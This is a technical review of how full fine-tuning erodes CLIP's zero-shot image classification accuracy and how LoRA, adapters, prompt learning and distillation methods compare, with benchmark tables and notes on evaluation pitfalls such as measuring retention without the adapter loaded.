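# Loss of zero-shot accuracy when CLIP is fully fine-tuned, and how LoRA and other parameter-efficient methods compare

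## How CLIP recognises images without training, and how the loss of that ability is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in January 2021. OpenAI trained them together on about 400 million images and their captions from the internet. CLIP can sort photographs into categories without being given labelled examples. A user types in the category names, and the model picks the one that fits each picture best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. A model's zero-shot accuracy on a dataset is the share of images it classifies correctly with no training on that dataset.

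People who need high accuracy on one task, such as telling pet breeds apart or identifying land use in satellite images, usually fine-tune CLIP on labelled images from that task. This tends to raise accuracy on the target dataset but lower zero-shot accuracy on other datasets, sometimes to almost nothing. Methods that train only a small set of weights, of which LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the best known, often reduce zero-shot accuracy less. But "fine-tuning" and "zero-shot accuracy" each cover several procedures, so two papers can use the same terms for measurements that aren't comparable.

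### Two encoders and one objective

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same size. When the backbone, the architecture of the image encoder, is ViT-B/32, a common choice for fine-tuning experiments, each vector has 512 numbers. ViT-B/32 is a "base"-size vision transformer that cuts each image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, or 49 patches for a standard 224-pixel input. CLIP scales every vector to length one, so the dot product of two vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

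Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, trained the two encoders on batches of image-caption pairs. A batch of B pairs allows B × B combinations of an image with a caption, and only B of them are true. For image i, the loss is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is the temperature, a number that training adjusts along with the weights. The loss is small when the image lies much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all the images, and the full objective adds the two. This is the contrastive objective.

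*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes CLIP's contrastive training as a classification task in which the captions in the current batch serve as the classes. Training therefore uses no fixed list of categories. An image's loss depends only on its relative similarity to the captions, so the loss would not change if the image moved closer to every caption by the same amount.

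### The zero-shot classifier

To classify a photograph, a user writes one sentence per candidate class, normally "a photo of a {class}". The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the photograph. The predicted class is the one whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the candidates are cat, dog and teapot, with invented similarities of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.16. CLIP chooses cat because it has the highest similarity. To get probabilities, CLIP divides each similarity by the temperature τ and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. With τ = 0.01 the scores are 27, 24 and 16, and the probabilities are about 95% for cat, 5% for dog and practically zero for teapot.

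Suppose someone fine-tunes the image encoder on satellite tiles, and the same photograph then scores 0.20, 0.22 and 0.12. The answer is now dog, although the text vectors have not changed. If all three similarities had dropped by 0.10, the answer would still be cat. Zero-shot accuracy responds only to changes in the order of the classes. When the pretrained scores of two classes differ by a few hundredths, a small shift in the image vector that affects them unequally is enough to reverse their order.

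The same procedure also works as a linear classifier, which matters for fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, stack the text vectors as the columns of a matrix, one per class, and multiply the image vector by it. For ViT-B/32 and three classes, the matrix has 512 rows and three columns. Most image-recognition networks have a linear classifier as their final layer, but the weights here come from the text encoder instead of labelled images.

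The wording of the class descriptions affects zero-shot accuracy. Researchers often average the vectors of several phrasings of each class, up to 80 for ImageNet, the standard dataset of 1,000 everyday categories. Goyal and colleagues saw zero-shot accuracy fall when they used a single phrasing instead. Comparisons of accuracy before and after fine-tuning therefore need to use the same phrasings.

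### What full fine-tuning trains

Full fine-tuning means training all the weights of the image encoder and, in some studies, the text encoder too. At least four procedures are called full fine-tuning or something similar.

| Variant | Weights that train | What the loss compares the image vector with | Role of the text route in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New linear classifier | Image encoder and classifier | The classifier's own columns | None, or only as the starting point |
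| Frozen text embeddings | Image encoder | Fixed text vectors of the target classes | In use throughout |
| Both encoders, cross-entropy | Image and text encoders | Current text vectors of all target classes | In use throughout |
| Contrastive | Image and text encoders | Captions of the current batch | In use throughout |

The standard recipe adds a new linear classifier and trains with cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for giving the correct label a low probability. *Lipsum-FT* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning without loss of robustness, describes starting the classifier from the zero-shot text vectors as common practice, and Goyal and colleagues do so in their baseline. The classifier can also start from random values. In both cases its columns begin to change at the first training step. After that, the loss does not depend on the text vectors, so the image vectors can drift away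 from them without lowering accuracy on the target dataset.

Training against frozen text embeddings removes part of that freedom, since images of the target classes have to stay near the embeddings of their class names. It doesn't constrain images of anything else. The contrastive variant, which Goyal and colleagues named FLYP after the title of their paper, turns every label into a caption and continues CLIP's original training. When there are few classes, a batch contains many images with the same caption, so the loss pushes an image away from captions that describe it correctly. Goyal and colleagues tried masking out these matching captions, but the resulting model was 1.3% worse on PatchCamelyon, a two-class dataset of tissue slides, so they left them in.

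They also tested the choice of loss separately from the choice of which encoders to train. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, replacing the contrastive loss with cross-entropy while still training both encoders lowered performance by 2%. Keeping the contrastive loss but freezing the text encoder lowered it by 2.5%. Both figures are for the target dataset, so the variants differ even before other classes are considered.

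Zero-shot classification remains possible after all four variants of fine-tuning, though its predictions may no longer be accurate. The image vectors keep the same number of dimensions, so a researcher can still compare them with text vectors for any class names. After the standard recipe, the researcher discards the linear classifier and uses CLIP's original text encoder. After a variant that trains both encoders, the researcher uses the trained text encoder, as Goyal and colleagues do, because the new image encoder and the old text encoder were not trained as a pair. The three variants that compare images with text also keep the zero-shot method in use, since they predict the target classes and any other classes with the same computation. The standard recipe bypasses that method during training by using a new linear classifier.

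In linear probing, researchers train only a classifier on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder, so zero-shot accuracy does not change. Accuracy on the target dataset is usually somewhat lower than with full fine-tuning.

### LoRA and other parameter-efficient methods

Parameter-efficient methods train a small set of weights and freeze the rest. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed their version for language models. They take a pretrained weight matrix W, freeze it, and add a trained correction:

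W + (α/r) BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the correction. Hu and colleagues initialise A randomly and B to zero, so BA is zero and the model starts out identical to the pretrained one.

CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder has 12 layers, each with a query matrix and a value matrix, which help govern how image patches exchange information. Each of these 24 matrices is 768 by 768 and holds 589,824 weights. At rank 8, A and B together hold 768 × 8 + 8 × 768 = 12,288 weights for each matrix, or 294,912 in all. LoRA therefore trains roughly a third of one percent as many weights as the whole image encoder contains, which is about 88 million.

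Published "LoRA" runs often train more than this. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) used exactly the set-up above, with rank 8 and α = 16, but also trained a linear classifier and the visual projection, the matrix that maps the encoder's 768 internal numbers to the 512 of the shared space. That projection has 768 × 512 = 393,216 weights, more than all the LoRA matrices together. It has no rank limit, and every zero-shot prediction passes through it. The total trained is still below 1% of the encoder, but the results of such a run reflect both LoRA and a freely trained projection.

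Training few weights with LoRA does not guarantee that the model stays close to the original, because rank limits the number of independent directions in which a matrix can change but not the size of the change. Hu and colleagues say that LoRA can express roughly what full fine-tuning can if it is applied to every matrix, the rank is high enough and the bias terms are also trained. They also point out that, with the Adam optimiser, changing α has about the same effect as changing the learning rate. Two LoRA runs with the same learning rate and different α therefore take steps of different size, and a learning rate that is moderate for full fine-tuning need not be moderate for LoRA.

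*Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, by Zanella and Ben Ayed, applies LoRA to the text encoder as well as the image encoder. It adds rank-2 corrections to the query, key and value matrices of both and trains them with cross-entropy on the similarities between images and "a photo of a {class}". The same calculation as before gives about 184,000 trained weights for ViT-B/16, a backbone with smaller patches. This method directly trains the image-text comparison used for zero-shot classification, whereas Xia's trains through a separate classifier.

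Comparisons also often include prompt learning, adapters and BitFit. Prompt learning, which CoOp made popular, freezes both encoders and replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few trained vectors, typically 4 or 16. CoOp therefore changes the text vectors but not the image vectors. Adapters are small extra modules. CLIP-Adapter adds a small network that modifies the encoder's output features and blends them with the originals, while Tip-Adapter stores the features of the labelled images and uses a new image's similarity to them as part of the score. BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that a network adds after its matrix multiplications.

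### Three tests that look alike

Papers on fine-tuning CLIP often promise better "generalisation", and the word covers three experiments.

Under a distribution shift, the classes are the same as in the target dataset but the images look different. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tune on ImageNet and test on five variants of it, including one of sketches, one of paintings and sculptures, and one of household objects in unusual positions. The fine-tuned classifier can label these images directly because it already has a column of weights for every class.

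An outside benchmark is a dataset with classes that differ from those used in fine-tuning. For a model fine-tuned on satellite tiles, one example is CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 everyday categories. The fine-tuned classifier has no outputs for these categories, so the model can only classify the images by comparing them with text describing each class. This test measures CLIP's zero-shot ability most directly.

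Testing on unseen classes of the same dataset is an intermediate case. Researchers divide one dataset's classes into two groups, train on the "base" classes and test on the "novel" ones. The class names are new, but the images come from the same source, so a model can benefit from having learned, for example, what aircraft photographs generally look like.

*Concept-Guided Prompt Learning for Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports separate experiments on domain generalisation, cross-dataset transfer and base-to-novel generalisation. *Anchor-based Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language Models* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes only between changes in image style and categories that were not in the fine-tuning data.

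The distinction between distribution shifts and outside benchmarks matters because fine-tuning can affect them differently. Under a distribution shift, the model has already seen labelled examples of the classes in the test, and that knowledge can outweigh any damage from fine-tuning. Goyal and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the average score on five ImageNet variants from 58.7% to 54.8%. On iWildCam, where pretrained CLIP did badly, fine-tuning raised the score on photographs from unfamiliar cameras from 11.0 to 35.0. On an outside benchmark, the model doesn't have this advantage unless the classes resemble those of the target dataset.

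The same dataset can test different things in different papers, depending on what the model was fine-tuned on. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tune on ImageNet, so ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings and sculptures, is a distribution shift. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) uses it as an outside benchmark, because Xia fine-tunes on satellite tiles, pet breeds, textures and traffic signs.

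### Retention, and scoring with the adapter on

Retention is zero-shot accuracy after fine-tuning as a percentage of the pretrained model's accuracy on the same benchmark. Pretrained ViT-B/32 scores 61.33% on CIFAR-100 in Xia's *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*. A fine-tuned model that scores 46.0% on the same images has lost 15.3 percentage points, and its retention is 46.0 / 61.33 = 75%.

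To calculate retention, the fine-tuned model's accuracy has to be divided by the pretrained model's accuracy from the same study. Xia's matched-learning-rate paper, from April 2026, gives 60.22% for the same backbone on the same benchmark, and dividing the 46.0% by that figure would give 76% retention. Using the other study's baseline makes little difference here, but the difference can be larger when the prompts are worded differently.

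Random guessing gives a retention above zero. On CIFAR-100, a model that guesses at random among the 100 classes is right 1% of the time, which is a retention of 1.6% against the pretrained baseline of 61.33%. On a ten-class benchmark where the pretrained model scores 90%, random guessing gives a retention of 11%. Single-digit retention therefore means that little usable ability is left on CIFAR-100, but it would be worse than chance on the ten-class benchmark. Retention can also slightly exceed 100% when fine-tuning improves accuracy on the outside benchmark.

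A weak baseline makes the ratio meaningless. Xia's April paper lists a pretrained accuracy of 0.20% on Flowers102, a dataset of 102 flower species, which is below the 1% expected from random guessing. Goyal and colleagues measured 71.2% on the same dataset with ViT-B/16. A mismatch between class names and label numbers would produce a figure as low as Xia's, though Xia's paper does not explain it. The fully fine-tuned model in the same table scores 1.37%, which would be a retention of 685%. The CIFAR-100 numbers in Xia's paper have a sound baseline.

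LoRA freezes W and stores A and B separately, so software that loads the weights in the usual way and ignores the adapter will compute image vectors with W alone. The score is then that of pretrained CLIP, and retention comes out at or near 100% however much the adapter has changed the model. Xia warns of this in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*. For the April study, Xia scored the LoRA models through the adapted image encoder and projection, replacing an older loader that had read only the base model. Full fine-tuning overwrites the original weights, so this error can inflate retention only for LoRA.

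Hu and colleagues describe adding (α/r)BA to W after training and storing the sum as an ordinary matrix, which removes the risk of evaluating the model without its adapter. If the weights have not been merged, a LoRA model that has learned its target task well but still matches the pretrained model's accuracy on an outside benchmark to the last decimal was very probably run on that benchmark without its adapter.

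A user can keep one copy of CLIP and choose to turn the adapter on for satellite tiles and off for everything else, without losing any zero-shot accuracy. This requires a way to identify which kind of image has arrived, and with that in place, storing the original CLIP alongside a fully fine-tuned copy works equally well. Retention measures the harder case, in which a single adapted model has to handle both kinds of image.

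## Measurements before and after full fine-tuning

The most direct way to measure the loss is to test CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on benchmarks, fully fine-tune it on a different dataset, and test it again. Studies that do this report results ranging from a loss of about 4 percentage points to accuracy no better than guessing.

### Training on one dataset

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Stop Learning*, found no benchmark for the problem, so they built one. They cropped 80 kinds of everyday objects out of photographs in MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned images, and trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on about 597,000 of these crops. They used cross-entropy loss on the similarities between each crop and the 80 class descriptions. They trained for 15 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which they cut tenfold after the tenth epoch. They tested the model on 351 ImageNet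 classes as an outside benchmark, and on caption matching with ordinary MSCOCO photographs, where the model has to rank the right caption first.

| Weights trained | Accuracy on the 80 target classes | Zero-shot accuracy on 351 other classes | Retention | Right caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained CLIP) | 25.4% | 62.6% | 100% | 69.3% |
| Both encoders | 74.2% | 44.2% | 71% | 32.5% |
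| Image encoder only | 74.1% | 38.8% | 62% | 34.7% |
| Text encoder only | 64.9% | 56.4% | 90% | 61.3% |

Training only the image encoder did more damage than training both encoders, although it changed fewer weights. Ding and colleagues suggest that each encoder needs to change less when both are trained. Full fine-tuning also halved caption-matching performance, which is more surprising because the test captions describe scenes full of the same 80 objects used in training. Ding and colleagues kept this overlap on purpose, expecting a good method to improve caption matching. Choosing among 80 object names doesn't require the model to keep information about anything else in a scene.

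The most successful remedy tested gave CLIP nonsense sentences, each made of ten words drawn at random from its vocabulary, and penalised the model when its image-to-sentence similarities departed from those of the original. With this penalty and both encoders training, zero-shot accuracy was 62.0% and target accuracy 72.8%. Another method froze CLIP and trained only scaling factors on the output of each block. It kept 63.8% zero-shot accuracy, slightly more than pretrained CLIP, but it learned less, reaching only 56.6% on the target classes.

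Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran a harsher version on CLIP alone in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a paper mainly about chatbots that accept images. They fine-tuned the image encoder of the larger ViT-L/14 with cross-entropy against the text vectors of the class names, using Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They trained a separate model on each of four datasets and tested every model on all four: CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 (its ten-category counterpart), MNIST (handwritten digits) and miniImageNet (100 ImageNet categories).

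| Fine-tuned on | Epochs | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 77.4% | 95.4% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| MNIST | 5 | 99.8% | 11.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| MNIST | 15 | 99.8% | 9.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 17.4% | 99.7% | 46.2% | 27.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 9.9% | 99.4% | 11.0% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 70.9% | 91.6% | 98.3% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | 39.6% | 85.9% | 99.3% | 46.6% |
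| miniImageNet | 5 | 72.9% | 89.2% | 65.7% | 98.6% |
| miniImageNet | 15 | 30.9% | 87.2% | 56.4% | 99.0% |

Random guessing scores 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other two, so after 15 epochs on digits the model's accuracy was at chance level on everything except digits.

Zhai and colleagues used the same recipe to fine-tune on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both datasets have 50,000 small training images of the same size and style, but CIFAR-10 has 10 categories and CIFAR-100 has 100. After 15 epochs, retention on miniImageNet was 59% for the model trained on CIFAR-100 and 7% for the model trained on CIFAR-10.

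The extra epochs on CIFAR-10 also did not improve target accuracy, which was 99.7% after five epochs and 99.4% after fifteen. Over the same period, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 46% to 11%. On digits and miniImageNet, most of the loss occurred by the fifth epoch, and the further loss came without higher target accuracy.

In *Fine-Tuning Can Cripple Your Foundation Model*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on one dataset, then ran a linear probe on each of several other datasets, using both the fine-tuned and the pretrained encoder. Linear probes don't use CLIP's text vectors, so they measure how much useful information the image features still carry, whether or not those features still line up with the text. Most ways of training the whole encoder lowered the probe scores, an effect they named concept forgetting, so some of the loss is in the image features themselves.

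### Training on several datasets in a row

Research on continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, has produced the largest body of before-and-after measurements for CLIP. *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark that most later papers use, Multi-domain Task Incremental Learning (MTIL). The model trains on 11 datasets one at a time, with 1,201 classes in total, covering aircraft, general objects (Caltech101), CIFAR-100, textures, satellite tiles, flowers, food, digits, pets, cars and scenes. Order I is alphabetical, starting with aircraft, and Order II is random, starting with cars.

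After each of the 11 training stages, the researchers test the model on all 11 datasets. A dataset counts as an outside benchmark until the model trains on it. The "Transfer" score averages each dataset's accuracy over the stages before that point, then averages the results across datasets. It covers only ten datasets because the first has no earlier stage. "Last" is the average accuracy on all 11 datasets after the final stage, and "Average" is the average accuracy over every dataset at every stage.

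Transfer therefore combines the accuracies of several models. The score for the second dataset comes from one model trained on one dataset, while the score for the eleventh comes from ten models trained on up to ten datasets. The metric mixes small accuracy losses early in the sequence with larger losses later.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with cross-entropy for 1,000 steps per dataset. Plain sequential fine-tuning reduced the Transfer score from 69.4 to 44.6 in Order I (64% retained) and from 65.4 to 46.6 in Order II (71% retained). The starting scores differ because each order omits a different dataset. Accuracy on cars, which come tenth in Order I, averaged 20.5% over the nine stages before the model was trained on them, compared with 64.7% for pretrained CLIP. But the Last score rose from 65.3 to 77.3, so fine-tuning would have benefited a user who needed only the 11 tasks.

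Accuracy on the second dataset in each order, measured after training on only the first, isolates the effect of one short training run. The size of the loss depends on the pair of datasets. After 1,000 steps on aircraft photographs, accuracy on Caltech101 fell from 88.4% to 67.1%, while after 1,000 steps on cars, accuracy on food fell only from 88.5% to 85.9%.

Zheng and colleagues then proposed ZSCL, which still trains all the weights but keeps the model close to the original CLIP through distillation and constraints on the weights. Distillation means training a model to reproduce another model's outputs. ZSCL uses 100,000 unlabelled ImageNet images as a reference set, along with sentences from a collection of web captions that need not describe the images. For each image, the current model and the original CLIP both compute a probability distribution over the sentences, and the loss penalises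 any difference. For each sentence, the loss likewise compares the two models' distributions over the images. ZSCL also adds a penalty that grows with the square of each weight's distance from its reference value, and it averages the weights at regular points during training, a technique related to weight interpolation.

Distillation alone raised Transfer in Order I from 44.6 to 58.9. Adding the weight penalty raised it to 67.6, and adding weight averaging raised it to 68.1, 1.3 points below pretrained CLIP. In Order II the full method scored 64.2. Its Last score in Order I was 83.6, compared with 77.3 for plain fine-tuning, so preserving CLIP's features also helped the model retain what it learned on the new tasks.

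Zheng and colleagues also varied each part of the distillation separately, starting from a default set-up that scored 56.8. Penalising movement of the feature vectors instead of changes in relative similarity lowered the score to 47.6. Using the previous task's model as the teacher instead of the original CLIP lowered it to 53.9, because each teacher had already drifted. The variety of the reference images mattered more than their number. Cutting the set from 100,000 images to 1,000 lowered Transfer by half a point, while drawing all the images from a single class lowered it by 3.7 points.

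### A second benchmark and its baseline

On MTIL, the model chooses only among the classes of the dataset that an image comes from. On X-TAIL, which Xu, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, it chooses among the classes of all the datasets together. This is harder even for pretrained CLIP, whose accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls from 68.2% to 37.2% because it can now wrongly pick classes from other datasets.

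*Decomposing and Composing* (Fa, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports few-shot results on both benchmarks, with five labelled images per class. In its table for X-TAIL Order 2, plain sequential fine-tuning has a Transfer score of 45.5 and pretrained CLIP has 56.8. The 56.8 is an average over all 11 datasets, while the 45.5 leaves out cars, which come first in that order. Over the same ten datasets, pretrained CLIP scores 56.0, so the loss is 10.5 points and retention is 81%.

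The same mismatch makes the loss in Order 1 look smaller than it is. Sequential fine-tuning scores 29.5, and the printed CLIP score is again 56.8. Order 1 leaves out aircraft, on which CLIP is weak, and CLIP averages 60.0 on the other ten datasets. Sequential fine-tuning therefore loses 30.5 points and retains 49% of CLIP's accuracy.

Changing the order of the same 11 datasets triples the loss on X-TAIL but barely changes it on few-shot MTIL, where full fine-tuning loses 18.2 points in Order 1 and 16.1 in Order 2. A likely reason is that X-TAIL keeps the names of already-learned classes among the possible answers. Order 1 trains Caltech101 and CIFAR-100 early, and the model can then give their general names for animals, flowers and vehicles to images from the specialised datasets that come later. Accuracy on pets in Order 1 is consistent with this explanation. Before training on pets, the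 model averages 72.6% on MTIL, where only pet breeds are possible answers, and 34.8% on X-TAIL. An X-TAIL loss therefore reflects both damaged recognition and a bias towards recently trained names, so MTIL is the better measure of recognition alone.

### LoRA and adapters in sequence

Fa and colleagues also ran ordinary LoRA on few-shot MTIL. They applied it to all the linear layers of both encoders in ViT-B/16 and merged the trained correction into the weights after each dataset. In Order 1, the Transfer score was 65.0 for LoRA, 51.2 for full fine-tuning and 69.4 for pretrained CLIP, so LoRA kept 94% of the pretrained score and full fine-tuning kept 74%. LoRA also had a higher Last score (73.8 against 67.1), so it did not keep its zero-shot accuracy by learning less. But the runs differed in learning rate as well as method. The rate for LoRA was 0.002, which is 200 times the highest rate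 that Zheng and colleagues tried for full fine-tuning.

Fa and colleagues train only part of a LoRA correction at a time. A rank-12 correction is the sum of 12 rank-1 matrices, and a small router picks the eight most relevant to the current data. After training on a dataset, the method merges only the four matrices that the router picked most often into the weights. An extra loss keeps new corrections at right angles to old ones. Transfer reaches 70.3, slightly above pretrained CLIP. Zero-shot accuracy fell as the method merged more matrices, from 70.5 with two to 67.2 with eight, though merging two gave a lower Last score than merging four.

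Other methods reach similar scores in a way that gives little evidence of retention. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Vision-Language Models via Task Subspace Projection and Dynamic LoRA*, use rank-4 LoRA in the first eight layers of both encoders and keep the original CLIP. For each dataset the model has learned, they store a compact description of its image features. They compare each new image's features with these descriptions, and if no match exceeds a threshold of 0.96, the image automatically goes to the frozen CLIP without LoRA.

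Fu and colleagues report a Transfer score of 69.4 on full-data MTIL in Order I, equal to the figure for pretrained CLIP. The exact match is partly luck, because the CLIP figure agrees dataset by dataset with that of Zheng and colleagues, whose test sets have different sizes. Fu and colleagues' few-shot table also lists pretrained CLIP at 92.9% on Caltech101, while their main table has 88.4%. Still, a working router should score close to pretrained CLIP.

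MoE-Adapter, which Yu and colleagues published in 2024, also sends unfamiliar images to the original CLIP. So does RAIL, the method introduced with X-TAIL, as shown in the table of Fa and colleagues, where RAIL's Transfer score equals that of pretrained CLIP to the last decimal on all ten datasets.

| Method, MTIL Order I | Images per class | Transfer | Are unfamiliar images sent to the frozen CLIP? |
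|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | none | 69.4 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | all | 44.6 | No |
| ZSCL (full fine-tuning with distillation) | all | 68.1 | No |
| L2P, DualPrompt, S-Prompts (prompt learning) | all | 52.2–53.2 | No |
| DIKI | all | 67.4 | Partly: it weakens the adaptation |
| MoE-Adapter | all | 68.9 | Yes |
| LoRA with routing (Fu and colleagues) | all | 69.4 | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | 5 | 51.2 | No |
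| Ordinary LoRA (Fa and colleagues) | 5 | 65.0 | No |
| Selective LoRA (Fa and colleagues) | 5 | 70.3 | No |
| RAIL | 5 | 69.4 | Yes |

Two experiments confirm that the router determines the Transfer score. When Fu and colleagues replaced their version of LoRA with ordinary LoRA and kept the router, Transfer barely changed, from 69.4 to 69.3. Fa and colleagues added their extra loss to MoE-Adapter. This changed its Last score, but Transfer stayed at 68.9. In a routed system, Transfer measures how well the router detects unfamiliar images, so it would stay near CLIP's score even if the adapted model had lost all its zero-shot ability.

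Training few weights does not guarantee that CLIP keeps its zero-shot accuracy when a method applies its adaptation to every image. The three prompt-learning methods train between 0.5 and 1.8 million weights, yet they lose about 16 points in Order I. In Order II, L2P scores 42.5 and S-Prompts 45.3, while full fine-tuning scores 46.6.

### A mild case: training on captions

In *CLIP-FMoE*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) start from ViT-L/14, the same backbone whose accuracy fell to chance in Zhai and colleagues' experiments. They train it on the images of CC3M, a web collection of about three million pictures, with long captions written by a language model. CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they split each long caption into about four shorter ones and add the original web caption. The loss is contrastive, like CLIP's own. This run is the baseline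 for their own method.

Average zero-shot accuracy over 11 benchmarks fell from 69.6% to 66.1%, or 95% of its original value. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 69.6% on flowers and from 77.9% to 69.1% on cars, but rose from 67.6% to 71.2% on scenes and from 62.6% to 65.2% on satellite tiles. Generated captions usually leave out the names of flower species and car models, which may be why accuracy fell most on those two benchmarks.

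The model improved at matching captions on MSCOCO, ranking the right one first for 63.8% of images, up from 56.4%. Ding and colleagues saw the corresponding score halve after training on object names from MSCOCO. Fine-tuning seems to preserve, and even improve, the abilities that the training loss exercises.

Tran and colleagues trained only selected feed-forward layers in both encoders, about 65 million of 428 million weights, so the run was not full fine-tuning. The loss may have been mild partly because the other 85% of the weights stayed frozen. Their other baselines suggest that the number of trained weights matters less than one might think. One of them keeps five copies of each selected layer and trains 323 million weights on the same data, and it scored 66.7%, slightly better than the simple run.

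### What separates mild from near-total loss

The breadth of the training data is the best-supported explanation for differences in how much zero-shot accuracy CLIP loses. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 runs use the same backbone, recipe, number of images and image style, but retention on miniImageNet is 7% after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and 59% after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, which has more categories. The loss is smallest after fine-tuning on CC3M, which is broader than any of these datasets.

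However, Ding and colleagues also trained on their 80 classes in eight successive groups of ten, with about the same total amount of training. Zero-shot accuracy ended at 50.0%, against 44.2% when the model trained on all 80 together. Narrow batches are evidently less harmful when the classes keep changing than when training stays on the same ten throughout.

Training length also matters, as the runs of 5 and 15 epochs show, but the number of steps is a poor measure of it because it ignores the learning rate. Ding and colleagues trained for about 90,000 steps, while Zhai and colleagues trained for six or seven thousand on CIFAR-10 and lost far more zero-shot accuracy. With Adam, one step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps gives a crude limit on how far any weight can move. That sum is about 0.06 for both studies. Yet when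 each trained the image encoder alone, retention was 62% for Ding and colleagues and between 7% and 15% for the CIFAR-10 model of Zhai and colleagues on the two 100-class benchmarks. The backbones and tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the training data matters as well as how far the weights can move.

Studies that changed the loss but kept the data give better evidence about the training objective than a comparison of Tran and colleagues with the rest, where the loss, the data and the set of trained weights all change together. When Ding and colleagues added their penalty on random sentences, zero-shot accuracy rose from 44.2% to 62.0% on the same crops. Distillation raised the Transfer score of Zheng and colleagues by 14 points. Both additions make the model compare images with text from outside the target classes, which contrastive training on millions of varied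 captions does automatically but cross-entropy over a short list of class names never does.

Zero-shot accuracy can fall because the image features have lost information, or because the information survives but no longer lines up with the text vectors. Before-and-after scores look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a test such as the linear probes of Mukhoti and colleagues.

Zhai and colleagues propose minority collapse as a theoretical explanation. When some classes have no training examples, the classifier's weight vectors for those classes become more alike until it cannot distinguish them. To demonstrate the effect, they trained ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, on half the classes of a dataset and then on the other half. Its accuracy on the first half quickly dropped to zero. The explanation fits CLIP less well. When only the image encoder trains, the frozen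 text vectors act as the classifier, so they cannot become more alike. Any collapse would have to be in the image vectors, and we cannot tell from the accuracy figures whether that happened.

A before-and-after study also has no comparison group. Zhai and colleagues reached 99% on every target dataset, but their design cannot show whether LoRA at the same learning rate, or full fine-tuning at a lower one, would have reached 99% with less damage. The sequential benchmarks do compare methods, but each method usually has its own learning rate, number of steps and optimiser. The 14-point lead of ordinary LoRA over full fine-tuning on few-shot MTIL could therefore come from the low rank, the settings or both. Separating these effects requires runs with the same settings, as in Xia's matched-learning-rate study.

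## Full fine-tuning and LoRA compared at the same learning rate and at similar accuracy

In 2026 Xia published two studies that compare full fine-tuning of CLIP with LoRA, using the same data, optimiser and set of learning rates for both methods. The April study reports averages over those rates, so it compares the methods at matched learning rate. The November study compares each method at its best rate, chosen on a small held-out validation set. On three of the four target datasets, the two methods were within two points of each other in target accuracy, which is close to a comparison at matched accuracy. LoRA kept far more zero-shot accuracy in both studies, but the size of its lead varies considerably with the learning rate, the length of training and the outside benchmark.

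### The two designs

Both studies use ViT-B/32 and the standard recipe with a new linear classifier. *Attention Heatmap Drift in a Contrastively Pretrained Vision–Language Model* (Xia, 2026), a second write-up of the April study, specifies that the text encoder stays frozen and is used only for the zero-shot test. Full fine-tuning trains the whole image encoder and the classifier. LoRA trains rank-8 corrections to the query and value matrices, plus the visual projection and the classifier.

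| | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target datasets | EuroSAT (satellite tiles), Oxford-IIIT Pets | The same two, then DTD (textures) and GTSRB (traffic signs) |
| Training images | Number not given | 1,600 for EuroSAT, 1,480 for Pets, 40 per class for the others |
| Epochs | 20 for EuroSAT, 30 for Pets | 6 |
| Batch size | 64 | 32 |
| Learning rates | 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ |
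| Random seeds | 5 | 3 |
| Runs on ViT-B/32 | 80 | 96 |
| Target accuracy | Best validation score of any epoch | Test images, scored once per run |
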